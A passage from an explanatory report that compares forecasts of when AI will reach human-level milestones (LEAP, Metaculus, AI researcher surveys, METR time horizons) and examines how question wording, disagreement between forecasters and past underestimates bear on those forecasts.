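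- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as human labour for the same work.

LEAP asked for the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80%, so the median year of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees this century. Counting the 20% chance that it does not, the chance of agreement reaches 50% in roughly 2057, judging by the experts' 75% date of 2065. The experts also gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, which becomes 20% after the same adjustment.

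### Wording and choice of respondents

These dates are hard to compare because they refer to different achievements.

| Who forecast, and when | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | AI replaces software engineers at a leading AI company | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, January 2026 | A demanding version of AGI | November 2033 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
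| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines can automate every occupation | 2098 |

LEAP's forecast date is late partly because its milestone covers every non-physical occupation. An AI that outperformed the best accountants, lawyers and programmers but not the best psychotherapists would not meet it. Kokotajlo's milestone requires only programming, and he assumes that companies develop AI as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing them down.

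The researchers' two answers are inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. By AI Impacts' definitions, the second milestone should therefore come no later than the first, but its median date is 56 years later. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs and of reasons someone would still want a human to do them.

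Small changes in a question's wording can also change the forecast. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which AI has a 50% chance of reaching a milestone, and others for the chance by a given year. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that differences in framing can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Language models largely drafted the report, which was published for the research organisation RAND, under the researchers' direction. It concludes that the movement towards earlier dates is better established than any particular date, which is sensible because an odd wording affects every round of a survey in much the same way.

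The AI Digest's readers forecast benchmarks much better than the superforecasters of 2022, but their task was easier because they were looking one year ahead instead of three and had already seen ChatGPT and the first reasoning models. Within the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was also almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risks. Accuracy on next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about 2050.

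Experts also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each person's uncertainty for the other half. Even when the median forecast is 2050, a large group may expect human-level AI much sooner and another may doubt that it will come this century.

### Whether forecasters now reject the three claims

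Forecasters do not regard AI as vaporware. No panel seems to have asked them whether AI works, but they expect two companies to take in $90 billion a year, so they must think customers are getting something they want.

They also increasingly expect AI to matter in the long run. LEAP uses a scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average level expected by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but hardly changed among the public. By spring 2026, experts put the chance of level 8 or above at 70%.

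The shift was modest, though. Of the participants who answered both times, three-quarters stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. Someone who expects AI to rival electricity can also expect its effects to be modest for years, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey in which only AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year if AI progressed rapidly.

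None of these panels asked directly whether AI will stop improving. The closest question was in the March 2025 survey, where 76% of researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. LEAP asked its experts how the panel would describe the state of AI in 2030. On average, they expected 28% of panellists to choose a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. The 28% is a forecast of how panellists will vote, not the probability of slow progress, and AI keeps improving even in the slow scenario.

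In spring 2026 the median expert in LEAP's survey expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and gave an even chance that it would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the experts expected growth to slow from a doubling every few months to one roughly every three years. At the recent rate measured by METR, a doubling every 131 days, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to eight hours by about March 2027.

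So the median expert in effect predicted that one of the fastest trends in AI would come close to a plateau. Superforecasters expected much less of a slowdown and predicted an eight-hour horizon in 2028. Some experts may have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure such a horizon, or may not have compared their two answers. But the forecasts do not show that the panel firmly rejected the plateau claim. It would be clearer to ask forecasters for the chance that the best model at the end of 2028 will do no better than today's best on a set of difficult tasks that developers have not seen.

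### Whether to raise forecasts now

Raising every forecast of AI progress by the size of the last underestimate would be right only if forecasters had not already corrected themselves. Todd says he had done so by the end of 2025, so a further correction could make his forecasts too high. The AI Digest's readers, who expected rapid progress to begin with, overestimated progress on one of the five benchmarks and were almost exact on two.

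LEAP's record is a better reason to raise forecasts. The institute had published the errors of the 2022 tournament and warned that its experts were underestimating progress on benchmarks, yet the panel's spring 2026 forecast for time horizons was nearly out of date before the survey closed. This suggests that the experts still give too little weight to recent trends when they forecast AI abilities over the next year or two.

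The correction should not be applied to forecasts of everything else. People who underestimated FrontierMath scores were right about GDP, so raising their forecasts of economic growth by the same proportion would have made those forecasts worse. We also don't yet know how large the bias is for distant dates, because none of those dates have arrived. Sarma and colleagues count this lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

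The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
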